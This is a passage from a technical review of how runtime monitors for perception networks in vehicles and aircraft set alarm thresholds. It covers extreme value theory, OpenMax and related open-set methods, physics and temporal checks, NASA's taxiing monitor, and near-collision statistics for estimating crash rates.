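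*FourStat* (2026), which detects anomalies in time series, describes three ways to set a threshold. Developers can read a quantile directly from the data, fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the values above a cutoff u, or fit the block-maxima distribution. Most work on monitors uses the generalized Pareto distribution, and traffic researchers apply the same extreme value theory to near-collisions.

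### From the tail to a threshold

Suppose k of n development values exceed u. The probability of exceeding u is then about k/n, and the probability of exceeding some higher value x is that fraction multiplied by the generalized Pareto formula. The engineers set the product equal to the false-alarm probability p they have chosen:

(k/n) · (1 + ξ(x − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ) = p

Dividing by k/n and raising both sides to the power −ξ gives

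1 + ξ(x − u)/σ = (pn/k)^(−ξ)

and solving for x gives the threshold:

x = u + (σ/ξ)[(pn/k)^(−ξ) − 1]

When ξ is zero, this becomes x = u + σ ln(k/(pn)).

In this example, k = 1,000 of n = 100,000 values exceed u = 10, and σ = 1. For p = 10⁻⁷, pn/k is 0.00001. The table also gives the result for p = 10⁻⁵, roughly the level of the largest of the 100,000 values.

| Shape ξ | Threshold for one false alarm in 100,000 | Threshold for one in ten million |
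|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 15.0 | 16.8 |
| 0 | 16.9 | 21.5 |
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 31.6 |

At the edge of the data, the three shapes give thresholds within 5 units of each other, but at an alarm rate 100 times lower, the thresholds span almost 15 units.

Misestimating the shape ξ in either direction can have serious consequences. Suppose the engineers estimate ξ as −0.1 and set the threshold at 16.8, but the true value is 0.1. Correct outputs will then exceed the threshold about 5 times in 100,000, which at ten images a second means a false alarm roughly every half hour instead of every 12 days. If they instead estimate ξ as 0.1 and set the threshold at 31.6, but the true value is −0.1, the tail of correct outputs stops at 20. The monitor will then accept outputs between 20 and 31.6, all of which are certainly abnormal.

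Distinguishing these shapes takes a lot of data. When ξ is near zero, the standard error of its usual estimate is about 1/√k for k independent excesses, or 0.03 for 1,000. A 95% interval around an estimate of zero then runs from about −0.06 to 0.06, which corresponds to thresholds from 18.3 to 26.6. With 30 excesses the standard error is 0.18, which is too large to distinguish reliably between the three rows of the table.

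*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a tail distribution to the top 2% of its scores, with a minimum of 30 scores, and uses the resulting formula to set a threshold that 1% of all scores should exceed. Half of the scores used in the fit are already above that threshold, so the formula does little more than smooth an ordinary quantile. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026), a method for detecting changes in data streams, uses the same formula and tests it at alarm rates of 1% and 0.1%. The paper mentions that the method could in principle reach rates below 1/N, where N is the sample size, but does not test that range.

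### How far the extrapolation holds for a network's errors

Junike and Oesting measured where the estimates stop being reliable. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 300 units to price American put options, contracts that give the holder the right to sell a share at a fixed price. A slower method gives a reference price, so they could calculate the network's error for any contract they generated. They drew 100 separate test sets of 100,000 contracts and fitted a tail model to the 270 largest errors in each set, those above about a third of a US cent.

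The estimate from one test set was that 0.26% of errors exceed this level, with an uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points. The true figure, from all the test sets together, was 0.25%. The estimate of the average excess, about 0.03 cents, was also almost exactly right. The estimates stayed accurate up to the error that 0.01% of contracts exceed. Beyond that they became unreliable, because the estimated end of the tail was too uncertain.

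In a test set of 100,000, about ten errors lie beyond the 0.01% level, so the estimates became unreliable where there were still some data, and well before the one-in-ten-million level in the worked example. The conditions were also more favourable than on a road. The contracts were independent draws from a fixed distribution, and Junike and Oesting could prove that the errors have an upper bound, which rules out a positive ξ. The standard estimators often gave a positive ξ anyway, so they built a new one that prevents it.

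Some form of tail model was still useful, because Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability of a large error without any assumption about the tail, greatly overestimated that probability. The developers of a distance-estimating network could apply the same analysis to labelled images to learn how often errors above, say, 5 metres occur. This would not identify which outputs contain those errors, as a monitor has to do for each image.

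### OpenMax

The best-known use of extreme value theory in a deep network is OpenMax, which *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) proposed as a replacement for softmax. Softmax has to assign every image to a known class, whereas OpenMax adds an "unknown" class. Classifying inputs from known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones is called open-set recognition.

After training, the developers take the training images that the network classifies correctly and average their logit vectors for each class. Each mean vector includes the class's own typical logit and those of related classes. An image of a hammerhead shark, for example, also produces high scores for other sharks and for large fish, but not for baseballs. The developers then measure the distance from each image's vector to its class mean, take the 20 largest distances for each class, and fit them with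 a Weibull distribution, one of the three types from the block-maxima theorem.

In operation, OpenMax revises the logits of the ten highest-scoring classes. For each of them it computes the distance from the new image to the class mean, and the Weibull distribution converts this distance into a probability w that the image is an outlier for that class. OpenMax then removes a share of the class's logit v. With i as the class's rank, the revised logit is

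v · (1 − ((10 − i)/10) · w)

The rank factor is 0.9 for the top class, 0.8 for the next and 0 for the tenth. The formula printed in the paper has 1 − w in place of w, which is evidently an error because it would penalize typical images instead of outliers. The total removed from the known classes' logits becomes the logit of the unknown class. The system then applies softmax to the revised logits and rejects the image if "unknown" has the highest probability or if the highest probability is below a separate cut-off.

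Suppose a ten-class network gives an image a logit of 10 for car, 5 for truck and 0 for the rest. Softmax gives car a probability of 0.99. If the image is far from both class means, with w = 0.8 for car and 0.5 for truck, OpenMax removes 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2 from car and 5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 2 from truck, which leaves 2.8 and 3. The unknown class gets the sum of the amounts removed, 9.2, which is the highest score. For an ordinary car, w might be 0.05 for car and 0.9 for truck. Then car keeps 9.55, the unknown class gets 4.05, and the system accepts the image as a car.

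Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an early network that recognizes 1,000 classes from the ImageNet photo collection. They used 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 images from 360 classes that the network was not trained on, and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns that the network confidently assigns to a class. OpenMax handled 9,847 more of these 80,000 images correctly than the unmodified network, and 3,450 more than softmax with the best possible cut-off, a gain of 4.3 percentage points over the latter. Part of that gain comes from the fooling images, on which OpenMax did particularly well. A car is unlikely to encounter such images unless someone deliberately displays them.

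The tail size, which is the number of distances used in the Weibull fit, controls how strict the monitor is. With a larger tail, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images but also more images of known classes, and beyond 20 the overall result got worse. Bendale and Boult chose the tail size by trying several values on held-out data, and they recommend including some unfamiliar images in that data. In the statistical argument for modelling the tail, engineers choose a false-alarm probability and derive the threshold from theory. OpenMax instead uses the Weibull distribution as a convenient curve, and its alarm rate depends on tuning.

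OpenMax often misses unknown classes that resemble known ones. An unfamiliar species of shark produces a vector close to the mean vector of a familiar species, so a tail model fitted to distances will not flag it. Bendale and Boult therefore kept the threshold on the highest class probability as a second check.

### MetaMax and the present standing of these methods

Twenty distances per class are very few for fitting a distribution. *MetaMax* (Lyu, Gutierrez and Beksi, 2022) replaces them with non-match scores. When the network correctly classifies an image of a car, the non-match scores are the logits of every class except car. With K classes, each image therefore yields K − 1 values instead of one distance. MetaMax pools these scores over all the images of a class and fits the Weibull distribution to the highest ones. It needs no class means or distances. In operation, it leaves the top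 class's logit unchanged and shifts score to the unknown class only from the runners-up.

The scores from a single image are not independent, so they add less information than the same number of independent scores would. Lyu and colleagues still report better results than OpenMax on several networks. They measured how well the method separates familiar from unfamiliar images with AUROC, which Yahiaoui and colleagues also used and on which guessing scores 50%. With six known and four unknown classes, MetaMax reached 99.7% on handwritten digits and 93.8% on CIFAR-10. With 20 known classes out of 200 in a set of small photographs, it reached 84.6%. OpenGAN, a rival method that trains an additional network, did better on all three, at 99.9%, 97.3% and 90.7%.

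More recent comparisons are less favourable to OpenMax. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (2025) compares it with other methods on photographs of African and Swedish animals:

| Method | African wildlife, AUROC | Swedish wildlife, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| OpenMax | 92.5% | 91.6% |
| ViM | 93.5% | 94.3% |
| PostMax | 94.2% | 80.6% |

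OpenMax is no better than plain softmax on one dataset and only slightly better on the other. ViM and PostMax are newer ways of scoring the network's internal values. Rankings of such methods are unstable, since PostMax ranks first on data from one continent and last on data from the other.

van den Bergh, Bisgin and colleagues (2026), in *Circumventing Magnitude Collapse via Modular Two-Stage Open-Set Recognition*, combined five ways of training a network with five ways of scoring its outputs, OpenMax among them. The best results came from scores that take account of the overall size of the internal values, which OpenMax does not do in their classification. They also found that when training includes examples of unfamiliar objects, results on small datasets do not predict results on large ones. Much of the early evidence in this field comes from small datasets.

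Engineers still extend OpenMax. *C²T-OpenMax* (2026) applies it to recognizing WiFi devices by their radio signals and sets the rejection cut-off using only known devices, as a monitor's developers would have to if they had no examples of unknown inputs. A related method, the Extreme Value Machine, models how close each training example lies to the nearest example of another class. Engelke, Gnecco and Sabourin (2026) note in *Extrapolation in Statistical Learning with Extreme Value Theory* that Vignotto and Engelke had found theoretical shortcomings in its use of extreme value theory.

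### The extremes of every layer

OpenMax uses only the logits. COMBOOD (Rajasekaran, Sajol and colleagues, 2026) records the largest and smallest values entering each activation layer, which applies a function such as ReLU. A network with 20 such layers yields 40 numbers per image, however many units it has.

These numbers are loosely block maxima, with each layer as a block. Rajasekaran and colleagues observed that the extremes of familiar images cluster around a single peak, so they transform the numbers to make the peak more symmetrical and treat the result as roughly a bell curve, rather than fitting an extreme value distribution. An image's score is its Mahalanobis distance from the average, which takes into account how much each number varies and which numbers vary together. An image whose extremes are individually ordinary can therefore still score as unusual if their combination is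 odd. COMBOOD adds this score to another based on the image's distance from its closest training images in the last hidden layer.

The AUROC figures show what the extremes contribute:

| Training images | Unfamiliar images | Layer extremes alone | Nearest neighbours alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Similar | 84.8% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Plainly different | 90.5% | 93.0% | 94.6% |
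| CIFAR-100 | Similar | 70.8% | 80.2% | 78.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Plainly different | 79.5% | 82.4% | 85.9% |
| ImageNet | Similar | 62.8% | 80.8% | 81.4% |
| ImageNet | Plainly different | 88.2% | 98.0% | 98.4% |

In every row, the extremes alone do worse than the nearest neighbours. Adding them helps most when the images are plainly different, but for CIFAR-100 it slightly worsens the detection of similar images. Individual results vary widely. For the CIFAR-10 network, the extremes separated photographs of house numbers almost perfectly (99.7%) but handwritten digits much less well (79.8%). On ImageNet-O, a set of photographs chosen because they mislead ImageNet classifiers, they reached 50.6%, which is no better than guessing.

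Rajasekaran and colleagues attribute the benefit of combining the scores to what each one omits. The nearest-neighbour score first divides every vector by its length, which discards information about size. The layer extremes restore some of that information.

Modeling 40 extremes at once is harder than the two theorems suggest. Engelke and colleagues explain that no single formula like the generalized Pareto distribution exists for several quantities, because their extremes can depend on each other in many ways. Two units may reach their highest values on the same images or never together. Some methods therefore split an observation into its overall size and its direction, and count how often each combination of large values occurred in the development data. A new image is suspicious if its observation is very large, or if it is large in a direction where few development images were. This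 would address the empty corners of a box monitor, since the developers would have a record of which units had been extreme together.

### Limiting misses instead of false alarms

All the thresholds so far come from the tail of ordinary values, so they control false alarms. Gruffaz and colleagues apply the theory to the opposite problem, in which missing a case is far worse than a false alarm. In cancer screening, for example, they aim for a miss rate below the roughly 1/N₁ that existing methods can achieve when the data contain N₁ known cases.

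For a monitor, the known cases would be wrong outputs from development. Suppose wrong outputs tend to have low scores and correct ones reach higher. The simplest cautious rule is to accept only outputs that score above every known error. But the next error may score higher, so Gruffaz and colleagues add a margin. They first test whether the largest values of the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, and if they don't, the rule accepts nothing. They then take roughly the √N₁ highest-scoring errors and calculate β, the average amount by which their scores exceed the next-highest error score. For a tail with ξ = 0, the margin is −β ln(1 − Q), where Q is a confidence level. For a negative ξ, the threshold is the estimated end of the tail.

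With 400 known errors, for instance, the calculation uses the top 20. If β is 0.5 and Q is 0.95, the margin is 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.5. If the highest score among the known errors is 6, the monitor accepts only outputs above 7.5.

The method was compared with many others on data about card fraud, corruption and two kinds of medical screening. The methods were ranked by how many harmless cases they cleared for each case they missed. A version that sets limits on each measured quantity separately did best on the corruption data and on one of the screening datasets. But each dataset contains at most about 500 known cases, so no test on them can confirm a miss rate far below 1 in 500.

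The theory also requires independent cases and a tail that has an upper end and rapidly approaches the generalized Pareto form. Common distributions such as the log-normal do not approach it rapidly. Gruffaz and colleagues concede that these conditions are difficult and sometimes impossible to check, and present the theory mainly as motivation for the method. In perception, label noise would be a further difficulty. The threshold starts from the single highest-scoring error, and if that output is actually correct but mislabeled, the monitor will reject far too many outputs.

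### Video frames are not independent draws

Spotorno, Fröhlich and Campos (2026), in *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale*, call such a threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". They ask engineers to account for dependence between values, the choice of u, model fit, parameter uncertainty, and changes between calibration and deployment.

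Dependence is hard to avoid with a camera because consecutive images show nearly the same scene. At ten images a second, 100,000 images take 2.8 hours to record. Suppose that each time a value rises above u it stays there for 20 images, as it might while the car follows an odd-looking lorry for two seconds. The 1,000 excesses in the worked example then come from only 50 separate events. The standard error of ξ is closer to 1/√50 = 0.14 than to 0.03, which is too large to distinguish the three thresholds of 16.8, 21.5 and 31.6.

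Engineers can keep only the highest value from each run of excesses, or use block maxima with blocks much longer than a typical scene. Both remedies estimate the uncertainty more accurately, but only more driving reduces it. Dependence also changes how a given alarm rate affects a passenger. If alarms come in runs of 20, a rate of one in ten million images amounts to one burst every 230 days of continuous driving, rather than a single alarm every 12 days. Sagar and colleagues add that the theorems apply in the limit of infinitely large samples, so they can be inaccurate for very small ones.

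### Where the tail begins

The theorem on exceedances holds in the limit as u rises, but in practice engineers have to choose a finite u. If u is too low, the fit includes ordinary values that don't follow the tail formula, and if it is too high, there are too few excesses for a reliable estimate. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* (2021) describes this as a trade-off between bias and variance, and there is no agreed rule for choosing u. For 100,000 values, the top 1% that Junike and Oesting consider reasonable gives 1,000 excesses, the 2% used in the spacecraft system gives 2,000, and the square-root rule of Gruffaz and colleagues gives 316.

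A low u can cause large errors even when the data are exactly normal. The normal distribution's tail has ξ = 0 in the limit, so the engineers might reasonably use the simpler formula for that case. The top 1% starts at 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, and values beyond that point exceed it by 0.34 on average. For p = 10⁻⁷, the formula gives a threshold of 2.33 + 0.34 × 11.5 = 6.2 standard deviations, but the correct threshold is 5.2. False alarms would be about 400 times rarer than intended, and the monitor would accept many abnormal values it should reject. The theorem is still correct, but 2.33 standard deviations is not high enough for its limit to apply.

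### When the distribution changes

The formula also assumes that the values in operation follow the same distribution as those in development. Engelke and colleagues make this explicit. In their framework, extreme inputs are rare samples from the development distribution that are bound to occur eventually, not samples from a different distribution.

A development set usually mixes conditions whose tails differ. Suppose 5% of the images come from night drives and these produce nearly all the extreme values. An overall rate of one false alarm in ten million images then means about one in 500,000 at night and almost none by day. A car driven mostly at night would have close to 20 times the intended number of false alarms, even with the same network and roads.

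One response is to keep refitting the tail during operation. *Spliced Binned-Pareto Distribution for Robust Modeling of Heavy-tailed Time Series* describes two such algorithms by Siffer and colleagues. SPOT updates the threshold as new values arrive, and DSPOT first subtracts a moving average so that slow drifts don't cause alarms. But a gradually failing camera also looks like a slow drift, so DSPOT could miss it. The spacecraft system limits threshold changes to 5% per time window, which prevents sudden jumps, but the threshold could still double in 15 windows if the scores rose steeply enough. Distribution-free thresholds, which drop the tail model, likewise depend on the new data resembling the old.

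### Unfamiliar inputs and the tail of familiar ones

Engineers with a perfect fit to the tail of correct outputs would know how often a correct output exceeds the threshold, but not how often a wrong one does, because that depends on the values the errors take. Raising the threshold can only lower the share of errors that exceed it. In the worked example with ξ = 0, raising the threshold from the observed maximum of about 17 to the calculated 21.5 makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, but any wrong output between 17 and 21.5 now passes.

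Many unfamiliar inputs don't reach the upper tail. According to van den Bergh and colleagues, the internal values for unfamiliar objects tend to be smaller overall than those for familiar ones. This makes sense if units respond to learned features, because an unfamiliar object has fewer of them. Engineers could apply the same formulas to the lower tail by reversing the sign of every value, but that helps only if unfamiliar inputs produce values low enough to stand out from ordinary ones.

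*TERMon* (2026) describes a monitor for small devices and compares it with a reference detector that reads eight internal statistics of a small image classifier. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the reference detector flagged only 4.9% of photographs of house numbers, which the classifier had not been trained on. Increasing the number of statistics to 232 raised this to 5.4%, while TERMon's own range check caught 13.6%. In contrast, COMBOOD's layer extremes separated house numbers almost perfectly from CIFAR-10 photographs. The networks and the measures of success differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the choice of values to monitor matters much more than how precisely engineers model their tail.

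## The case for taking limits from physics and from near-collisions

Observed ranges and tail models both measure how rare a value was in development. Engineers trained in traditional safety work object that rarity is the wrong thing to measure. A record-high distance estimate can be harmless, but if a car seems to move 6 metres closer in a tenth of a second, something is wrong even though each distance is common on its own.

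These engineers would set a limit where an output becomes physically impossible or where the situation becomes dangerous. The monitor can reject an impossible output because it must be wrong, but an output that indicates danger may well be right, and rejecting it would remove a warning when the vehicle needs it.

### Checks on what an output means

Physics can set limits on a pedestrian detection because people know how tall pedestrians are, whereas an activation of 11 has no meaning outside the network and so can't be checked this way. In a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an object H metres tall at a distance of Z metres is about 1,000 × H/Z pixels high. An adult of 1.7 metres at 20 metres is therefore about 85 pixels high. If the network outputs a "pedestrian" box 300 pixels high at that distance, the person would have to be about 6 metres tall, so the box, the label or the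 distance must be wrong.

The position of a box can also be impossible. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, the feet of someone 20 metres away appear 75 pixels below the horizon. Nobody standing on that road can have their feet above the horizon, so a monitor can flag any pedestrian box whose bottom edge is there. This rule assumes that the road is flat and that everyone is standing on it, so it can raise a false alarm when that isn't true, such as when someone is on a footbridge.

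Developers can write each rule as a model assertion, a short function that takes the network's recent outputs and returns a warning if they can't all be true. The assertion needs no access to the network's internal values and no examples of errors, but somebody has to think of the rule first.

Data-label abstraction is a compromise between such rules and the observed range. The 2021 monitor for bounding boxes mentioned earlier takes its limits from the labels that people drew on the training images. If every labelled pedestrian whose feet are in the bottom quarter of the image is at least 150 pixels tall, a 20-pixel pedestrian there is suspicious, even though 20-pixel pedestrians are common higher up in the image. Because the limits come from labels, the network's mistakes on the training images can't widen them. But they still depend on what the developers collected, so the lorry with the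 wind-turbine blade would set off this monitor too.

### Checks over time

Consecutive images allow stricter checks, because objects can't move or change arbitrarily fast. Suppose a network reports the distance to the car ahead ten times a second, and the last four values are 40.2, 40.1, 40.0 and 34.0 metres. The final step is 6 metres in 0.1 seconds, a closing speed of 60 metres per second (216 km/h).

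A closing speed of 60 metres per second is possible if the monitored car is travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) and an oncoming car at 35 metres per second (126 km/h). But just before, the closing speed was only 1 metre per second. A change of 59 metres per second in a tenth of a second requires an acceleration of 590 metres per second squared, about 60 times what hard braking achieves, so at least one of the distances must be wrong.

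The check doesn't show which distance is wrong. The network may have been measuring the wrong car until the newest image, and rejecting the new value would then leave the vehicle with a distance that is 6 metres too long. A cautious system would act on the shorter distance until later images show which is correct.

Developers also have to allow for ordinary measurement error. If each distance can be off by 1 metre, the difference between two of them can be off by 2 metres. Over 0.1 seconds, that changes the implied speed by 20 metres per second. Measuring over a full second reduces the error to 2 metres per second, but the car travels 25 metres in that time. The check also misses gradual errors. If the estimate drifts by 0.1 metres per image, the apparent speed is off by only 1 metre per second, but after ten seconds the distance is wrong by 10 metres.

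Labels should be stable as well, since a van doesn't turn into a bicycle and back within three images. A label that keeps changing is a warning sign, as it was before a test car's fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Objects shouldn't vanish for a single image either, although a pedestrian can disappear behind a tree. A check for such gaps can recognize one only when the object reappears, and by then the vehicle may already have acted on the image in which the object was missing.

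Engineers can state such rules precisely in temporal logic, which adds expressions such as "always", "until" and "throughout the last two seconds" to ordinary logic. He, Schumann and Yu (2022), in *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, use it to monitor a network that estimates an aircraft's heading error h, the angle between its direction and the runway. One of their rules is

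(−10° ≤ h ≤ 10°) or not H[2 s](h < −10° or h > 10°)

Here H[2 s] means "throughout the last two seconds". The rule is violated only when the estimates have been outside the range for two full seconds. Another rule allows at most three shorter excursions in 20 seconds.

This removes many of the false alarms that a plain range check would raise, but adds a delay. The aircraft taxis at less than 5 metres per second, so it covers less than 10 metres in two seconds. A car travelling on a motorway at 30 metres per second would cover 60 metres in the same time.

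### Disagreement between two systems

Engineers can also run two driving systems side by side and compare their results, which may reveal errors that nobody wrote a rule for. They still need to decide how much disagreement to tolerate, and they can calculate that limit from the widths of the car and the lane. A car 1.9 metres wide in a 3.5-metre lane can shift sideways by 1.6 metres in total without leaving the lane. If the two systems' planned positions for the next two seconds differ sideways by more than 1.6 metres, at least one plan leads out of the lane. Engineers can set this limit without knowing how often the systems differed by that much in development.

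The comparison cannot detect a mistake that both systems make. Suppose each is wrong in 1% of scenes. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in only 0.01% of scenes, and the comparison can catch nearly every error. If half of each system's errors are shared, both are wrong in the same way in about 0.5% of scenes, and the comparison misses half of each system's errors. Networks trained on the same images are likely to make some of the same mistakes.

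A disagreement between systems also doesn't show which one is right. With three or more, the vehicle can ignore the one that disagrees with the rest, as Aslam and colleagues do, but that one may be the only system that detected a pedestrian. With two, engineers need another reason to prefer one, such as a record of which performs better under which conditions.

### NASA's monitor for a taxiing aircraft

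The aircraft system that He and colleagues studied shows how simulated consequences can be used to set a limit. A camera on the wing of an unmanned aircraft films the runway, and a network estimates the aircraft's heading error and its cross-track error (the sideways distance from the centre line). A simple controller uses these two estimates to steer the aircraft as it rolls at a low, constant speed. The researchers, from NASA, its contractor KBR and Boeing, ran the experiments in the X-Plane flight simulator.

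The danger is that the aircraft leaves the runway, so the researchers recorded the largest cross-track error in each run. They varied the starting position and heading, because a real aircraft won't always start exactly on the centreline. Almost no runs stayed within 30 feet (9 metres) of the centreline, about half stayed within 40 feet, and all stayed within 50 feet.

Even here, physics doesn't determine the limit by itself. The edge of the runway sets an upper bound, but a much tighter limit would make the system fail on almost every run. In the experiment, runs that started to the left of the line succeeded much more often than those that started to the right, a weakness that a single limit would have hidden.

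He and Schumann (2024) report in *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* that each run takes about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take 50 hours. Their analysis software, SYSAI, therefore fits a statistical model that predicts the largest cross-track error from the starting conditions. It chooses the next runs at the model's predicted boundary between safe and unsafe starts, then refits the model with the results. The safety envelope is the set of starting conditions for which the predicted error stays below 40 feet.

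To use the envelope in operation, the monitor approximates it with a simple shape, such as an ellipse, and checks whether the aircraft's initial position and heading lie inside. Suppose the ellipse is

(cross-track error / 20 feet)² + (heading error / 10°)² ≤ 1

A start at 10 feet and 5° gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, so the system may begin. A start at 15 feet and 8° gives 0.56 + 0.64 = 1.2, so the monitor blocks the start, although each value is within its own limit. These numbers are invented, but they show how an envelope can exclude dangerous combinations that separate limits would allow.

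He and Schumann list nearly thirty rules for the monitor. The following are typical:

| Rule | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| The starting position and heading lie inside the safety envelope | A run that is likely to stray too far |
| The network's estimates stay within fixed limits | Absurd estimates |
| The estimates neither jump nor stay frozen | An unstable network or a stuck image |
| The aircraft isn't right of the line and pointing further right for more than 10 seconds | Leaving the runway |
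| The system operates only between 9:00 and 14:30 | Dark images and the aircraft's own shadow |
| Dirt on the lens doesn't cover a sensitive area for long | Losing parts of the image that the network relies on |

The time limits come from simulated runs at different hours. The network was trained on images taken at 9:00. Images from earlier in the day were too dark for it, and in the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway that caused it to make errors. In the study by He and colleagues, the success rate was satisfactory only between about 9:00 and 13:00, and He and Schumann report a drop after 14:00, so a rule that permits operation until 14:30 looks lenient.

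The rule about dirt perhaps best illustrates the argument against basing a monitor on rarity. The researchers placed a black square at different points in the camera image and measured how well the aircraft stayed on course. In many places the square made no difference, but near the horizon and close to the front wheel it could make the system fail. A monitor based on rarity would treat all these images as about equally strange, while NASA's monitor raises an alarm only if the dirt is where it causes harm. He and colleagues point out that shutting the network down for any spot of a certain size would cause many false alarms.

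When a rule fails, a switch passes control to a simpler fallback, or the aircraft stops and contacts a remote operator. In the 2024 version, the monitor can also switch to a second network that performs worse overall but is less sensitive to dirt. The second network takes over when a spot appears in an area the first network relies on. Another rule limits how often the monitor may switch, because switching back and forth could itself be dangerous.

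The main weakness of this design is that the envelope describes the true cross-track error, which nobody knows while the aircraft is moving. The monitor can take the starting position from the navigation system, although He and Schumann don't treat its measurements as verified. During the run, the limit on cross-track error applies to the network's estimate. If the aircraft is 45 feet off the line and the network steadily gives an estimate of 5 feet, the monitor accepts it. The choice between the two networks has the same problem, because it depends partly on an estimate from one of them.

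The case study also relies on a simulator, and the sensitive areas of the image may differ for real cameras and runways because they depend on how the network was trained. Neither paper reports how many errors the rules catch or how often they raise false alarms, so the case study shows that engineers can derive such limits but doesn't establish whether they work.

### Measuring how close a collision was

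On a road, the counterpart to leaving the runway is a collision. Engineers who build automatic braking systems have developed threat metrics, which measure how close a vehicle is to colliding. One familiar metric is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if they carried on as they are. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, favours the brake threat number, which divides the braking a vehicle needs to avoid a collision by the braking it is capable of. At a value of 1, the driver or system has to brake as hard as possible, and above 1, braking can no longer prevent the collision.

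If the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is v²/(2d), where v is the closing speed and d is the gap. The following two situations have the same time to collision, and in both the car can brake at up to 8 metres per second squared.

| Closing speed | Gap | Time to collision | Required deceleration | Brake threat number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 3 m | 1.5 s | 0.67 m/s² | 0.08 |
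| 20 m/s | 30 m | 1.5 s | 6.7 m/s² | 0.83 |

The first situation happens constantly in slow traffic, and a light touch on the brake resolves it. In the second, the driver has almost no margin left. A time-to-collision limit of 1.5 seconds would treat the two alike.

A high brake threat number can trigger emergency braking, but it is not evidence that the perception network has made an error. If the car ahead really is 30 metres away and the gap is closing at 20 metres per second, the danger is real and the network's output is correct.

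### From near-collisions to a collision rate

Collisions are too rare to count during development. To show with 95% confidence that a vehicle has at most one rear-end collision per 3 million kilometres, developers would have to drive it 9 million kilometres without one. Near-collisions are much more common, so traffic researchers use extreme value theory to estimate collision rates from them.

They record the highest brake threat number in each encounter and fit the generalized Pareto distribution to the peaks above some level u. In the previous approach, engineers chose a false-alarm rate and calculated the threshold. Here the threshold is fixed at 1 and the researchers want to know how often the vehicle will reach it. If k peaks exceeded u over a distance M, the average distance between collisions is

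M / (k × P(X > 1 | X > u))

where P is the probability, according to the fitted distribution, that a peak above u also exceeds 1.

*TRUST-ME* (Nilsson, Åsljung and Fredriksson, 2018), a report on a Swedish research project, describes a test of this method on 250,000 kilometres driven by professional test drivers, mostly in Germany and Sweden. The driving produced about 130,000 peaks. The researchers checked the 600 most extreme against video and sensor data, because a few false peaks among them could distort the whole estimate.

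For comparison, they derived a collision rate from German statistics. In 2014, vehicles in Germany drove about 740 billion kilometres and had 2.4 million accidents, of which 16% were rear-end collisions. Assuming that each driver causes half of the rear-end collisions they are involved in, a driver causes one every 3.85 million kilometres.

Three automatic methods for choosing u gave quite different results:

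| Start of the tail, u | Peaks above u | Shape ξ | Estimated distance between collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.170 | 5,429 | 0.10 | 3 million km (90% interval 1.22 to 8.38 million) |
| 0.190 | 3,477 | 0.13 | Shorter than the German figure, which is inside the 90% interval |
| 0.337 | 176 | −0.09 | Far longer than the German figure; lower end of the 90% interval 3.74 million km |

The first estimate is close to the German figure. Nilsson and colleagues calculate that counting collisions would take 59 times as much driving to give an interval of similar width, about 15 million kilometres and five collisions. The extrapolation is fairly modest. The vehicles produced 5,429 peaks above 0.17 in 250,000 kilometres, or about one every 46 kilometres. At one collision per 3 million kilometres, about one in 65,000 such peaks reaches 1, which is only 12 times rarer than the highest peak in the data.

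But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the fit closest to the German figure describes the most dangerous events poorly, with peaks above 0.4 deviating from the curve. The fit to only the 176 highest peaks follows the data better at the top and implies that these drivers hardly ever crash. That could be right, because trained and rested test drivers should have fewer collisions than the average driver. Nilsson and colleagues suspect that the tail contains two kinds of behaviour, since people react more strongly once a situation becomes serious.

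Time to collision failed because the fit implied that the vehicles could never have a rear-end collision. With roughly 1,000 extreme events, all three methods gave a negative ξ, so the fitted tail ended before time to collision reached zero. The confidence intervals also excluded a collision. Most of the extreme events came from traffic moving at less than 10 metres per second, where a short time to collision is often harmless.

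Åsljung found that the choice of metric matters less in a simulation method that uses the metric only to rank scenarios by danger and then explores the dangerous ones further. Extreme value theory is more sensitive to this choice because it uses the sizes of the values as well as their order.

Other researchers have since applied the approach to driver assistance. Morando (2025), in *Extreme value analysis for safety benefit estimation of adaptive cruise control*, fits block maxima of the brake threat number to compare the risk of collision with and without cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead. *A Novel Approach for the Safety Validation of Emergency Intervention Functions* (2024) covers emergency intervention systems, whose developers must show that hazardous interventions are rare enough. Showing this by direct observation would again take a very large amount of driving.

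In *Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis*, Wu, Rahrovani and colleagues (2026) analyze the brake threat number again, using field data from Volvo vehicles. They weigh several criteria to choose u, which addresses the main weakness of the earlier analysis, and estimate the mean time between failures with confidence intervals. They present these estimates as a basis for deciding whether a system is ready for release.

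### Monitoring a fleet after release

Åsljung proposes continuing the analysis after release. A manufacturer would collect brake threat numbers from all its vehicles, keep updating the estimated collision rate, and withdraw the software if the rate was too high.

The alternative is to count collisions. Suppose the manufacturer allows one collision in 3 million kilometres, but a new release causes one every 300,000. After 600,000 kilometres the fleet will have had two on average. One collision is weak evidence against the release, because a release that just meets the requirement has an 18% chance of at least one over that distance, but its chance of two or more is below 2%. A monitor that counts collisions would therefore typically need to record two to provide good evidence against the release.

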